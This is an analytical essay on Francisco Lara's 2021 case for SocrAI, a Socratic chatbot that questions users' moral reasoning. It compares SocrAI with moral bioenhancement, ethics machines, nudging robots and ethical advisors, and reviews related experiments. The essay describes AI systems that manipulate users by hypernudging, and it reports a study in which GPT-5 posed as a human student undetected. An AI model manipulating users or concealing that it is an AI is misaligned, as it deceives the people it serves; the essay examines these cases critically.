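# Francisco Lara's 2021 case for a Socratic AI assistant for moral enhancement

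## Autonomy and the four kinds of moral enhancement Lara rejects

Moral enhancement is the deliberate attempt to make people morally better. Parents and schools have always attempted it, but since the early 2000s philosophers have used the term mostly for attempts that rely on new technology: drugs, brain stimulation and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2021), Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada in Spain, asks whether AI could improve people morally more effectively than a human teacher could. He argues that it could, if it trains people to reach moral decisions by their own reflection and does not push their behaviour directly. He proposes a chatbot, SocrAI, that questions its users about their moral reasoning and never tells them what is right. The idea goes back to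 a 2020 paper he wrote with Jan Deckers. The two recall that they began working together when Lara visited Newcastle University in 2017, and that both already had doubts about improving people by biological means.

The wider debate began with philosophers who wanted to strengthen emotions such as altruism, or weaken aggression, by acting on the brain. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, gave the best-known reason for trying: humans now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and moral education is probably too weak to guarantee that nobody uses them. They had earlier written that safe and effective moral enhancements, if ever developed, should be compulsory. John Harris became one of their most persistent critics. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he trusted upbringing, education and better thinking in general, and feared that a treatment aimed at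 moral emotions would take away people's freedom.

Lara shares the fear, though he means something different by freedom. He examines four kinds of moral enhancement, one biological and three that use AI, and rejects them all because he thinks they reduce a person's autonomy or at best fail to increase it.

### Two senses of autonomy

Harris wants to protect the possibility of doing wrong. He takes the phrase "free to fall" from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God explains that he made humans strong enough to stand but left them free to fall. On Harris's view, a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also abolish virtue: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." Lara thinks this is the wrong objection and borrows a thought experiment from Savulescu and Persson to show why.

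In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) describe the God Machine, a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter any of them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit murder, torture, rape or something equally grave, making them have a change of heart or forget the idea. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion. Someone who never contemplates murder would live exactly as they would have without the machine. Harris had objected to a related thought experiment of theirs, in which a mechanism in one person's brain would override any decision to do wrong. He compared it to being in a locked room, which you are not free to leave even if you do not know it is locked. Persson and Savulescu answer that if you wanted to stay anyway, you stay freely, because the lock played no part in your decision.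 Lara concludes that having fewer options does not by itself make people less free. He adds that we do not usually think a person of strong moral conviction, who sees no alternative to doing the right thing, is less free than a scoundrel.

Robert Sparrow objects to the thought experiment in *Better living through chemistry*, arguing that the machine could make people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally, since whoever is behind it holds power over them. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything that removes the chance to choose to be good could count as moral enhancement. Lara can accept much of this because he needs the machine only to show that the problem with moral bioenhancement (moral enhancement by biological means) is not a lack of options. The would-be murderer whose mind the machine changes has also clearly lost autonomy in the sense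 that Lara goes on to defend.

That sense is self-determination. An action is autonomous when the person governs it, rather than an outside will. Lara thinks this requires two things. People must identify with the values behind their actions after some rational thought, which means stepping back from the desires they happen to have acquired and asking whether they endorse them. They must also have the confidence, resolve and self-control to act accordingly. A man who gives a tenth of his income to charity because his parents did, and has never wondered why, fails the first requirement, while a woman who concludes after careful thought that she ought to give, but never gets round to it, fails the second. Lara also describes autonomy as a balance between feeling and reason that people have to strike for themselves, which is hardest in dilemmas and unfamiliar situations.

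### Drugs and brain stimulation

Forcing a moral treatment on someone would violate their self-determination, but Lara argues that bioenhancement erodes autonomy even in a person who asks for it. A drug that makes someone more altruistic changes their attitudes without involving their reasoning, so they are a "passive recipient" of the change. Cognitive therapy and adult education also change people, but they take time and effort. The patient or student can think about each change as it comes, accept some and refuse others, or quit.

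He also worries about what a sudden change does to a person's life story. Lara doesn't object to beliefs and character shifting over the years, so long as the person can fit the shifts into a coherent account of who they are. He cites research on patients with deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. Some struggled to adopt a new self-image, and some became depressed because they felt alienated from their new identities. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an implant is a much more drastic intervention than a pill and these people were patients, not volunteers for moral improvement.

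Savulescu and Persson answer the charge that drugs bypass reason by imagining a pill that "clarifies the view" a habitually selfish man has of other people. He would still have to deliberate and learn, but he would now see other people properly. In their 2016 exchange with Harris, they say much the same about sympathy. Enhancing it means making someone feel more of it *in response to reasons*, such as another person's suffering, and a drug that clouded awareness of the suffering could not do that. If they are right, the charge applies only to badly designed drugs.

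Lara does not really contest this, but he replies that no such pill is in prospect. Improving moral attitudes without harming autonomy would require "fine-tuning" the emotions to suit each individual and circumstance, which he did not expect neuroscience to achieve in the near future. A cruder drug might remove the anger that grave injustice calls for. Harris had already asked how a treatment could weaken bad aversions without also weakening good ones, such as our aversion to someone who tortures the people we love. He called this a "baby and bathwater" problem and allowed that it might be solvable.

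So the case against bioenhancement is narrower than Lara makes it sound. It applies to the drugs of 2021 and the ones he could foresee, but not to a drug that was precise enough. Advocates and critics of bioenhancement hardly disagreed about the state of the science. Harris quotes Persson and Savulescu as admitting that biomedical treatment of moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent".

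### Ethics machines

AI does not alter the brain, so Lara expects it to pose less risk to autonomy, and he tests that expectation on three designs. An invented case helps show how they differ. A woman knows that her father is terminally ill, but he does not. She thinks she should hide the diagnosis from him because she believes that bad news shortens lives and that silence is not lying. She has examined neither the factual claim nor the claim about what lying is.

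An ethics machine would take the decision away from the person. The idea comes from machine ethics, a field that tries to give machines ethical criteria so that they can operate alone in morally difficult situations, such as when a driverless car cannot avoid hitting someone. On Lara's account, the philosopher Eric Dietrich would have machines replace human decision-makers altogether, while the computer scientist James Gips would have them override or correct human decisions. The appeal is that machines would be impartial and consistent, whereas people tire of deliberating and favour themselves and their own group.

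Lara objects that if doing right means obeying a machine whose criteria its designer chose, people's reasons for acting morally always come from outside them. He also has doubts about whether anyone could build such a machine, but his objection doesn't depend on them. In the invented case, the system determines that the father should know and sends him the hospital report. That may be the right outcome, but it doesn't change what the woman believes.

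### Nudges

A nudge, in the sense Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized, is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing incentives. For example, a cafeteria might put apples where customers will notice them. Lara sorts nudges by their effect on thinking. Some supply information. Others interrupt the mental shortcuts people use when they decide in a hurry, for instance by recommending a period of reflection before a big step. He does not object to either kind, but he does object to nudges that deliberately trigger those shortcuts to move people in a direction the designer has chosen.

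His example comes from *Robotic Nudges*, in which the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ron Arkin imagine companion robots that steer their owners towards social justice as John Rawls understood it, with equal basic liberties for all and inequalities only where everyone gains from them, the worst-off in particular. Such a robot could smile when a child shares a toy and mimic disappointment when the child refuses. It could also find free time in an adult's schedule and nudge her towards helping in a literacy campaign. Borenstein and Arkin use Rawls only as an illustration, and they leave open whether anyone should build such robots. They also discuss whether owners should have to switch the nudging on ("opt in"), be able to switch it off ("opt out"), or have neither choice ("no way out").

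The owner is formally free to refuse any nudge. Lara replies that this freedom means little when the technique works by bypassing her deliberation, and that it produces blind acceptance. Some of the philosophers he cites call the technique manipulation. The "opt in" setting partly answers the objection, because the owner has chosen in advance which way the robot will nudge her. But Lara has already argued, about drugs, that initial consent does not justify a method that bypasses reasoning each time it operates, so to be consistent he must say the same about nudges.

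Lara thinks AI makes the problem worse. He borrows the legal scholar Karen Yeung's idea of "hypernudging", in which a system learns from a user's past behaviour and keeps rearranging the options so that the intended one appeals to that user. Sunstein had defended nudges on condition that the public could see and scrutinise them. Lara thinks an AI assistant can't meet this condition because machine-learning algorithms are too opaque.

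Lara makes an exception for the philosopher Michał Klincewicz, who proposed robots that nudge people towards the ancient Stoics' practical advice not to worry about what one cannot control, not to brood on the past, and to notice when an emotion is irrational. Lara thinks these nudges clear the way for reflection. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, are less comfortable with the proposal because it ties the user to a Stoic framework that may not suit her. They have a point, since advice not to worry about what one cannot control is already a view about how to live.

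In the invented case, a robot that exploits shortcuts might play the woman recordings of her father's voice every evening and droop whenever she changes the subject, until she gives in and tells him. A Stoic robot might prompt her to separate the illness, which she cannot change, from the conversation, which she can, and then let her decide.

### Ethical advisors

An ethical advisor takes the user's values as given and recommends what to do based on them. In the version Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, the user ranks values from a list and the system works out what they imply. Savulescu and Maslen claimed this would increase autonomy by helping people overcome their natural psychological limitations.

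Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no stake, feels no passion and is always consistent. Their proposed software would apply the user's own principles with something like this judge's knowledge, impartiality and consistency. A shopper who cares about animals but has no time to investigate egg producers could ask it which eggs to buy. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires could choose a version that Catholic experts had helped to program. Basic filters would stop the software from recommending theft or killing.

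Lara grants that this is progress, since the user supplies the values and makes the final decision. But the system does all the reasoning. The user need not understand how the advice follows from her values, so Lara expects that her moral abilities would not improve and that, without the system, she would decide as she had before. He also thinks she would be less likely to reconsider her values once she believed that a reliable machine was applying them. He points out that Savulescu and Maslen recognised that their system might encourage deference more than "deep reflection".

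Giubilini and Savulescu's article contains a partial answer. An advisor will sometimes recommend things its user finds hard to accept. It might advise a utilitarian, who wants to do the most good for everyone impartially, to give half her income to charity. She might settle on giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism asks too much and give it up. Either way, the advice has made her think. The software could also ask her questions to find out her values, and introduce her to options she had not considered.

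This works only when the advice is surprising. Suppose the woman ranks her father's comfort above candour. She has reason to wonder why if the advisor recommends telling him, but if it recommends silence, it confirms her view and she leaves without having examined her belief about bad news or her idea of lying. The system's questions do not help much, since their main purpose is to collect her values so that it can apply them. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, objected instead that Savulescu and Maslen's system was not robust enough to guide what people do. He preferred a machine that presents moral arguments from theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism. A user who followed such an argument would at least understand her conclusion, though it would come from a machine that argues from a particular theory.

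The underlying disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. Giubilini and Savulescu think a person gains autonomy when she becomes better able to act on the values she has, while Lara thinks she must also have worked through those values herself.

### Does the argument hold?

Lara's reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing counts as moral enhancement unless it raises a person's autonomy.
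2. Drugs, ethics machines and shortcut-triggering nudges lower autonomy, and ethical advisors leave it roughly where it was.
3. So none of them is moral enhancement.

The conclusion follows, but premise 1 needs more support than Lara gives it. He says that autonomy is crucial to well-being and to what a person is. That is a good reason to regret any loss of autonomy, but it does not show that nobody can become morally better without gaining some. To reject drugs, he needs to claim only that a treatment which reduces autonomy is no enhancement, but to reject advisors he needs the much stronger claim that whatever fails to increase autonomy is no enhancement either. He argues only that if moral enhancement consists in a greater ability to make one's own decisions autonomously, advisors do not provide it. This gives people who define moral enhancement differently no reason to change their minds.

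The philosopher Thomas Douglas defines moral enhancement differently, as an intervention that we can reasonably expect to leave someone with "morally better future motives, taken in sum" (quoted in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*). If a man's racial hatred faded after a course of tablets, without his having given it any thought, he would have undergone moral enhancement by Douglas's definition but not by Lara's. Harris would doubt the example because prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. Still, if the tablets worked, it would be odd to insist that the man was no better than before.

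Even if a treatment reduces a person's autonomy, the benefit to those whom that person would otherwise have harmed might justify it. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* finds versions of this argument in several authors. David DeGrazia warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, since moral behaviour also matters, however free it is. Savulescu and Persson say that the absence of victims of serious crime would outweigh any loss of freedom under the God Machine. The review also cites Bronstein, who questions whether moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

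Lara mentions the reply but says he will not assess it. He uses it as a benchmark, asking whether AI could bring the same benefits with no loss of autonomy. This is reasonable if a Socratic chatbot could bring benefits on the same scale. It is hard to see how it could in the case that most worried Persson and Savulescu, the handful of people who would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. Such people are unlikely to volunteer for questioning about their values. Premise 1 also does not settle what anyone should do, because a government could agree with Lara that a drug which reduces violence is not moral enhancement in his sense and still want the drug.

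Premise 2 is strongest for ethics machines. For drugs, whether it holds depends on how precise the drugs are, as Lara concedes in his response to the clarifying pill. For advisors, it is a prediction about what happens to people's moral abilities when a system reasons for them, and only a trial in which users later had to decide without help could confirm it.

### Advisors that learn from their user

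Giubilini and colleagues, again including Savulescu, have since revised the advisor design. They now criticise earlier advisors, including their own, for treating a person's values as fixed inputs. They argue that values shift with experience and that people often do not know what their values are until they have to choose. They propose iSAGE, a language model that would be fine-tuned on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media activity, questionnaire answers and perhaps records of behaviour. When asked for advice, it would infer from this material which values the user tends to put first and what she would therefore probably do. It would also give its grounds and degree of confidence, and could point out where the user's conduct diverges from the values she professes. In their example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long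 hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE would show her that the gaps between visits home are growing and that her career has been gaining priority relative to her family.

This meets part of Lara's objection. Because the system would explain its grounds, the user could follow and dispute its reasoning from her values to its advice. A record of her own inconsistencies might also unsettle her more than a list of values she once ranked. But a history of choices shows what someone tends to do, not whether she should do it. In the invented case, iSAGE might report that the woman has shielded relatives from bad news before, but that habit is no reason to keep quiet now. Unless she thought to ask, she would also learn nothing about whether bad news shortens lives.

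Giubilini and colleagues cite research in which language models' high-confidence predictions of users' preferences, based on personal profiles, were over 80% accurate, but they acknowledge that nobody had yet tested such abilities in personal moral guidance. They worry that an unflattering portrait could discourage people or make them doubt their own judgment, and that the model's predictions might become self-fulfilling.

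More recent work on advisors gives more weight to the user's own thinking. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* combines several language models and describes the advisor's role as supporting human deliberation. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* is closer to Lara's proposal. It describes advisors that support moral development through Socratic dialogue, and reports the view that they should get people to question their assumptions and reason independently, rather than act as moral authorities.

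## How the Socratic assistant is meant to teach

Lara developed his alternative to these assistants first with Deckers and then alone. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (online 2019, print 2020), Lara and Deckers divided moral enhancement by AI into three kinds. Exhaustive enhancement corresponds to the ethics machines of Lara's later paper, and auxiliary enhancement to its ethical advisors. Socratic enhancement is their improved version of the auxiliary kind. The system starts without a list of values. The user proposes a solution to her problem, the system questions it, and she decides.

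Lara and Deckers drew on precedents in teaching software. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, who had been severely burned in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. The program periodically asked whether he should be allowed to die, then offered information that might change their minds. An app from Santa Clara University had users score an action for utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, and used the total to tell them whether to reconsider. Lara and Deckers wanted a voice assistant that could give this kind of guidance on any problem a user brought to it.

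### Six functions in one conversation

They give the assistant six functions. The hypothetical case of the woman who wants to hide her father's diagnosis can show how these might work in an invented conversation. She begins by saying that she will not tell him, because bad news would shorten his life and keeping silent is not lying.

The assistant starts with *empirical support*. Facts alone cannot prove a moral judgment, but a judgment can fail because it rests on a false factual claim. So the assistant asks the user why she thinks bad news shortens lives. She mentions an uncle who died within weeks of hearing his diagnosis, and in doing so realises that he might have died then anyway.

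For *conceptual clarity*, Lara and Deckers would have the system draw on dictionaries, records of how people use words, and the work of ethicists, since terms such as "death", "guilt" and "person" carry moral assumptions. Suppose a woman changed the subject when her father asked if he was getting better. The system asks her whether that counts as lying. She decides that she did not lie but did mean to deceive him.

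*Argumentative logic* covers fallacies and conflicts between a person's judgments. Lara and Deckers imagine someone who defends one action because it promotes everyone's happiness but demands another out of respect for a person, regardless of its effect on everyone's happiness. The system should ask for a further criterion that reconciles the two. The woman has mentioned how angry she was when her brother hid his debts to spare her worry. The assistant asks why he was wrong if she is right. She says she would have wanted to know, then wonders whether her father would.

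Strict logic can lead to absurd conclusions, so the assistant also tests *ethical plausibility*. It tells users what the main ethical theories hold and when their own views depart from common opinion or the law, without treating either as correct. The assistant asks the user whether she knows that many people think a diagnosis belongs to the patient. She says she does, and replies that a patient can also choose not to hear it.

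*Awareness of personal limitations* depends on sensors that would detect lack of sleep, hunger, unusual hormone levels, heat or noise. The woman has slept for three hours, so the assistant asks whether she wants to settle this tonight. She returns the next day and decides to find out how much her father wants to know. The last kind of help is *advice on carrying out a decision*. The assistant asks whether she has thought of raising the subject while his doctor is there to answer questions.

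She ends with a view she did not hold at the start, and the assistant has not told her what is right. This works partly because she is candid and quick. The sample questions that Lara and Deckers supply are also blunter than the ones in this example. About half are open, such as "What makes you think that?" The rest begin with "Are you aware" or "Do you know" and judge the user's reasoning, for example by telling her that her claim has no scientific basis or that two of her assertions contradict each other.

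The sixth function fits badly with the others. The software would use information about the likely effects of the user's decision on other people and the environment to advise her how to act in line with her moral position. Lara and Deckers compare it to the systems that help doctors reach a diagnosis, but it also resembles the ethical advisors they criticise. The user has examined her values by this stage, but she gets no practice in applying them.

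### What the 2021 paper changed

Lara names the assistant SocrAI and calls it an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that applies moral criteria without live human input. On the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale, it would be a level 3 "explicit ethical agent", which represents ethical principles and adapts them to the situation. Level 1 is for machines that merely have ethical effects, and level 2 is for machines whose designers have built in safe behaviour. Level 4 is for full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and Lara claims none of these for SocrAI.

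In their earlier paper, Lara and Deckers denied that computers could make moral judgments at all. They describe a man called Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and sees nothing wrong with it. On an island he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. Lara and Deckers argue that a computer would compare the animals with mussels on measures its designers had chosen in advance, and would advise him to treat them the same way. Geoff, however, could respond to something the designers had not thought to include. If the animals spoke to him as he was about to boil them, for example, he might be moved to stop. Lara and Deckers add that they know of no computer that is sensitive to human interests.

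The change is partly one of definition. The "ethical judgements" that Lara now attributes to SocrAI are mainly checks on whether an answer is clear, consistent and well supported, and the earlier paper had already accepted that computers could imitate logical judgments. But the mussels are a problem for the assistant too, because to ask a good question it must pick out what matters in a situation its designers did not foresee. If the 2020 argument were right, the assistant would have nothing to ask Geoff about the talking animals. Today's language models would certainly mention them, whether or not the models feel anything, so the argument no longer holds as a claim about what a machine can point out.

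SocrAI's design is a hybrid, a term Lara takes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The designers build in rules of good reasoning ("top-down"), and the system learns from experience how to conduct a conversation ("bottom-up"). It could also adapt the rules to cope with unfamiliar replies. Designers who give a machine moral principles, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, must specify what happens when they conflict. Lara thinks rules about reasoning will seldom conflict, because clear concepts, valid arguments and true premises usually go together. That is plausible for those three, but ethical plausibility is also on the list, because a valid argument can have a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. In such cases, the user cannot both follow the argument, as one rule requires, and reconsider it, as another does.

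Lara chose IBM's Project Debater and OpenAI's GPT-3 as technical models for SocrAI. Project Debater argued with people about complex issues, using evidence extracted from legal and academic databases. GPT-3 was a language model that could perform many tasks after a few instructions and examples. Lara mistakenly writes that GPT-3 needed no pre-training on a large body of text, when in fact it acquired its abilities through such training. He recognizes that designers would have to adapt these systems, because he thinks their purpose is to convince people, which SocrAI should not try to do.

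| | Lara and Deckers | Lara | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers first and decides | The user | The user | Kept |
| Functions | Six | The same six, plus cognitive empathy, with the help of virtual reality | Added |
| Design | Voice assistant with databases and sensors | Built-in rules and learned tactics | Added |
| Moral judgment by machines | Impossible | SocrAI is an "artificial moral agent" | Reversed, partly by redefinition |
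| Emotional design | A "personality" similar to the user's | No imitation of the user's emotions | Reversed |
| How to earn trust | Show past success, simplify the algorithms | Let the user ask where information comes from | Reversed |

### Why Lara expects people to learn

Lara expects the assistant to teach users mainly because they have to propose an answer, defend it against questions and revise it if the defence fails. He predicts that with practice they will come to do this unaided. The prediction is reasonable, but he has no trial to support it. He also suggests that video games could supplement the dialogue by letting users apply their skills in simulated situations.

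A person can also take part in a dialogue without reflecting. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues that when a chatbot makes recommendations, users can answer its questions from whatever desire is strongest at the moment, so it proposes a more inquisitive chatbot. SocrAI is already inquisitive, but the woman in the invented case could still answer every "why?" with "because I love him".

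Lara thinks people's willingness to put up with the questions depends on which Socrates the assistant resembles. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates professes ignorance and exposes the ignorance of others, who often turn tense and hostile. Euthyphro breaks off the discussion because he is in a hurry, and Protagoras postpones the rest of his. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife, because he has no wisdom of his own but helps others give birth to theirs. Lara wants SocrAI to follow the midwife model. He thinks people cooperate with this kind of questioner either because they enjoy inquiring together or because they can tell that the questioner is helping them develop rather than pushing a doctrine. He relies on the second motive because he doubts that anyone will feel much fellowship with a machine.

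The 2020 paper already uses the image of the midwife, but many of its sample questions sound more like the Socrates who drove Euthyphro away. Lara admits that the process will confuse people and often be unpleasant. He adds that users' spare time, attention span, education and curiosity will probably matter. He also concedes that only people who agree to some extent with Socrates that "an unexamined life is not worth living" will be willing to take part. That is a large concession for a theory of moral enhancement, because those people probably need the assistant least.

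### Letting errors run on

Lara says there would be "no problem" if SocrAI found that the best way to make a user more precise was to leave his inaccuracies alone and follow his argument to the end. Good teachers do this. The assistant might accept the woman's claim that silence is not lying, then ask her to suppose that her own doctor had kept quiet about her test results. If she protests, she has found the flaw herself and will probably remember it better than a correction.

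But a tactic that a machine has learned and does not disclose is as hidden as the AI nudges Lara objected to. He could reply that this tactic exercises the user's reasoning, while the nudges he rejects bypass it. That is true if the user finishes the conversation. If she leaves halfway, she may become more confident of her mistake, because an assistant she trusts to catch errors has let it pass.

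Lara later returned to nudges. *Rage against the authority machines* reports that he and Rodríguez-López proposed that a Socratic assistant could use "Socratic nudges". They consider a nudge manipulative if it imposes someone else's criteria, if the user could not easily work out its purpose, or if it is too hard to resist. They approve of a coloured light that warns the user she is in no state to deliberate, and of a reminder that she used to say the opposite. They reject questions worded so that she drifts into doubt without noticing. Although doubt suits SocrAI's purpose, she would notice the wording, if at all, only after it had worked, when it was too late to object.

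They do not discuss letting a mistaken argument continue uncorrected. By their standard, this tactic looks suspect because the user discovers it only at the end. But she can then go back over every step of the argument, which is harder to do with a slanted question. The simplest remedy would be to tell users at the start that the assistant sometimes follows a mistaken argument to see where it leads. Without some such warning, Lara is too quick to say there is "no problem".

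The two authors are more lenient about encouragement. They would let the assistant tell users how their progress compares with other people's, but only when the comparison is flattering. They accept that some users would find this harder to resist than others. Users who knew the policy could also infer from the assistant's silence that the comparison was unflattering.

### Evidence from language models

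Experiments with language models are relevant to two parts of the proposal, the assistant's own reasoning and its effect on people's reasoning. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues built AMAeval, a test for potential moral assistants. They liked the Socratic proposal but criticized Lara and Deckers for not specifying which patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow.

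Their test has two steps. A model first turns an abstract value into a rule for a particular situation, such as what loyalty requires of a daughter whose father does not know he is dying. The researchers call this abductive reasoning, because the model must find a rule that would count as loyal to follow. The model then judges whether an action and its consequences satisfy the rule, which is deductive reasoning. For each step, the models graded arguments that people had already graded, and wrote their own arguments, which a separately trained model graded.

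The researchers tested 18 models whose weights anyone can download. The best, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.19 out of 100, and the worst scored 24.53. Finding a rule was generally harder than applying one. When Qwen wrote its own arguments, about 70% passed on the first step and 97% on the second. However, the automatic marker agreed with human grades only about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also left out closed models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. And a model that can produce a good moral argument may still be bad at helping someone else produce one.

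Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, studied how people reason alongside an AI. They asked 217 university students to discuss whether a driverless car should be programmed to sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, protect the passenger, or choose at random. The students talked by text for ten minutes in 93 groups of three. In 31 groups, all three members were human. In the others, GPT-5 was the third member and posed as a student, and most participants did not notice it was an AI. In 29 groups it played a supportive teammate who sought consensus, and in 33 it played a contrarian who questioned people's assumptions.

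The researchers then calculated what share of each student's claims came with a reason or a qualification. The average was 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian AI and 0.76 in the all-human groups. Only the supportive AI made a statistically significant difference compared with the all-human groups (p = 0.028). Both AIs kept the discussion closer to its original themes, which could mean better focus or less exploration.

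This fits Lara's preference for the midwife only loosely, because the supportive AI was warm and agreeable, and by 2021 Lara wanted to keep emotional influence out of the design. The contrarian's result is more awkward for him, since questioning people's assumptions is most of what SocrAI would do. About a fifth of the students changed their decision after the discussion, but neither AI significantly affected whether they did so or how complex their written reasons were afterwards. One short chat cannot show whether anyone learned to reason better alone, as Lara's proposal requires.

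### Attempts to build it

Jon Rueda, then a doctoral student at Granada, said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, although Lara had told him that some companies had been in touch. In August 2025, Galatolo and colleagues still described the philosophical work on AI moral assistants as purely theoretical. Anyone can now make a rough imitation of SocrAI by instructing a chatbot to ask questions without giving opinions, but it would lack SocrAI's sensors, and nobody would have tested whether its questions improve anyone's reasoning.

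Psychotherapy researchers have built something closer to SocrAI. *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)* describes a system in which one copy of GPT-4o plays a therapist and questions the user. A second copy monitors the conversation and advises the first on how to keep it Socratic and on topic, and a third acts as an outside rater. The user sees only the first. SocrAI could use the same arrangement, with the supervising model checking each question against the rules of good reasoning. But therapists can assume that some beliefs are worth loosening because they cause distress, whereas SocrAI would have to question people's moral beliefs without knowing in advance which ones should change.

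## Neutrality and pluralism about values

Lara thinks one strength of SocrAI is that it would question people's moral beliefs without relying on a moral theory of its own. He argues that if a designer built values into the assistant and the conversation led the user towards them, the values she ended up with would not really be hers, however much she had taken part. He also sees a practical advantage in that people of any ethical persuasion could use SocrAI, whereas earlier programs for moral decisions were based on particular moral theories. JEREMY, for example, was utilitarian, and MedEthEx drew on Rawls and W. D. Ross.

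Lara's assistant, SocrAI, would be neutral about substantive values, which are views about what is good or right, such as "doctors must never deceive patients". It would still have procedural values, which are standards for reasoning well, such as "do not condemn in your brother what you excuse in yourself", and it would be strict about consistency, clear concepts and true premises.

### What Lara takes from procedural moral enhancement

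This approach comes partly from Schaefer and Savulescu's *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016). They wanted to make people such as judges, jurors and members of ethics committees more likely to reach correct moral judgments, without deciding in advance which judgments are correct. They started from an early paper in which Rawls defined "competent judges" by their abilities, not their opinions. They list six such abilities: logical competence, conceptual understanding, empirical competence, openness to revising one's views, empathetic understanding and avoidance of bias.

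Lara notes that the functions he and Deckers proposed in 2020 overlap with this list on logic, concepts and facts. In 2021 he adds a version of empathetic understanding, but he does not make openness or avoidance of bias a separate function.

Bias is the hardest problem for the procedural approach. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as letting irrelevant factors influence a moral judgment, and they admit that this presupposes a view about what is irrelevant. Hardly anyone will object to counting race as irrelevant, but people disagree about whether favouring one's compatriots is a bias or a fair priority. Schaefer and Savulescu therefore fall back on counting a factor as a bias only if the person herself considers it irrelevant. They concede that, on this definition, a thoroughgoing racist who takes race into account is not biased.

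They also have a different goal from Lara's. They want judgments that are more often right, whereas he wants judgments that are more fully the person's own. He therefore has to explain why someone who reasons more independently is also morally better.

### Empathy without compassion

The function Lara added is cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks and feels without necessarily sharing the feeling or wishing to help. He excludes compassionate empathy because it includes the wish that the other person not suffer, and teaching that wish would mean teaching a substantive value. He also distrusts compassion itself. Charities already use virtual reality to arouse compassion for suffering people and animals, and he thinks such compassion is partial and easy to manipulate.

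SocrAI would use virtual reality to let the user control an avatar whose movements matched her own, so that she could see a situation from someone else's position with very little effort of imagination. To guard against bias, the avatar should represent a role and not a particular personality. For example, a woman whose father is dying might find herself in a hospital bed while relatives avoid her questions.

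That could teach her something about being a patient, but she can't learn what her father wants from an avatar that represents only a role. Schaefer and Savulescu warn that a person's own reaction to an experience does not show how others would react. Her father might prefer not to be told, even if she would hate it. Whoever writes the scene also influences her conclusion, for example by making the patient lonely among cheerful relatives or content not to know.

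The experimental evidence is mixed. Martingano, Hererra and Konrath (2021), in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*, pooled 43 studies with 5,644 participants. They found that virtual reality aroused compassionate feelings but did not seem to make people better at imagining other perspectives, which is roughly the opposite of what Lara needs. Virtual reality also increased empathy no more than cheaper methods, such as reading about people and imagining their experiences. The researchers suggest that cognitive empathy may take effort, including using one's own imagination. If so, the ease that Lara counts as an advantage may be the problem. That ease also fits poorly with the rest of his theory, in which people learn by doing the work themselves.

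Findings from other reviews differ. Ventura, Badenes-Ribera and colleagues (2020) found that perspective-taking improved by about half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.88), with no significant change in empathy, but they had only nine samples. Canet and Marin-Garcia (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* that a 2024 meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues also favoured cognitive empathy. Their own review covers 85 studies of headset experiences about people at risk of exclusion or stigma. They conclude that emotional empathy responds more readily, while cognitive empathy seems to need longer and more embodied engagement.

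This leaves open the possibility that Lara's proposal would work, because his users would control an avatar and could return to it many times. But Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken straight after the experience, so their review cannot show whether any gain lasts. For now, SocrAI might work as well without the headset, by asking the woman to describe the past month as her father would.

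### Would a neutral trainer produce sophists?

Lara himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that without a substantive value to measure progress by, the training might improve only people's ability to argue, whatever their position. The assistant would then be less like Socrates than like the sophists, the professional teachers of ancient Greece whom Plato accused of caring more about persuasion than truth.

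Lara replies that procedural requirements constrain moral judgments more than the objection implies. He argues that if people had to make their judgments consistent, conceptually precise and factually grounded, they would have to give up many of the most widely accepted positions, and the remaining ones would be demanding and highly specific. He gives no example of a position they would have to give up.

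Schaefer and Savulescu give the example of someone who believes that every corrupt politician deserves punishment, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he should go unpunished because of his good work. These beliefs are inconsistent, so she has to give up one of them. They also argue that defences of slavery often rest on false claims about racial inferiority, so better knowledge of the facts would weaken those defences.

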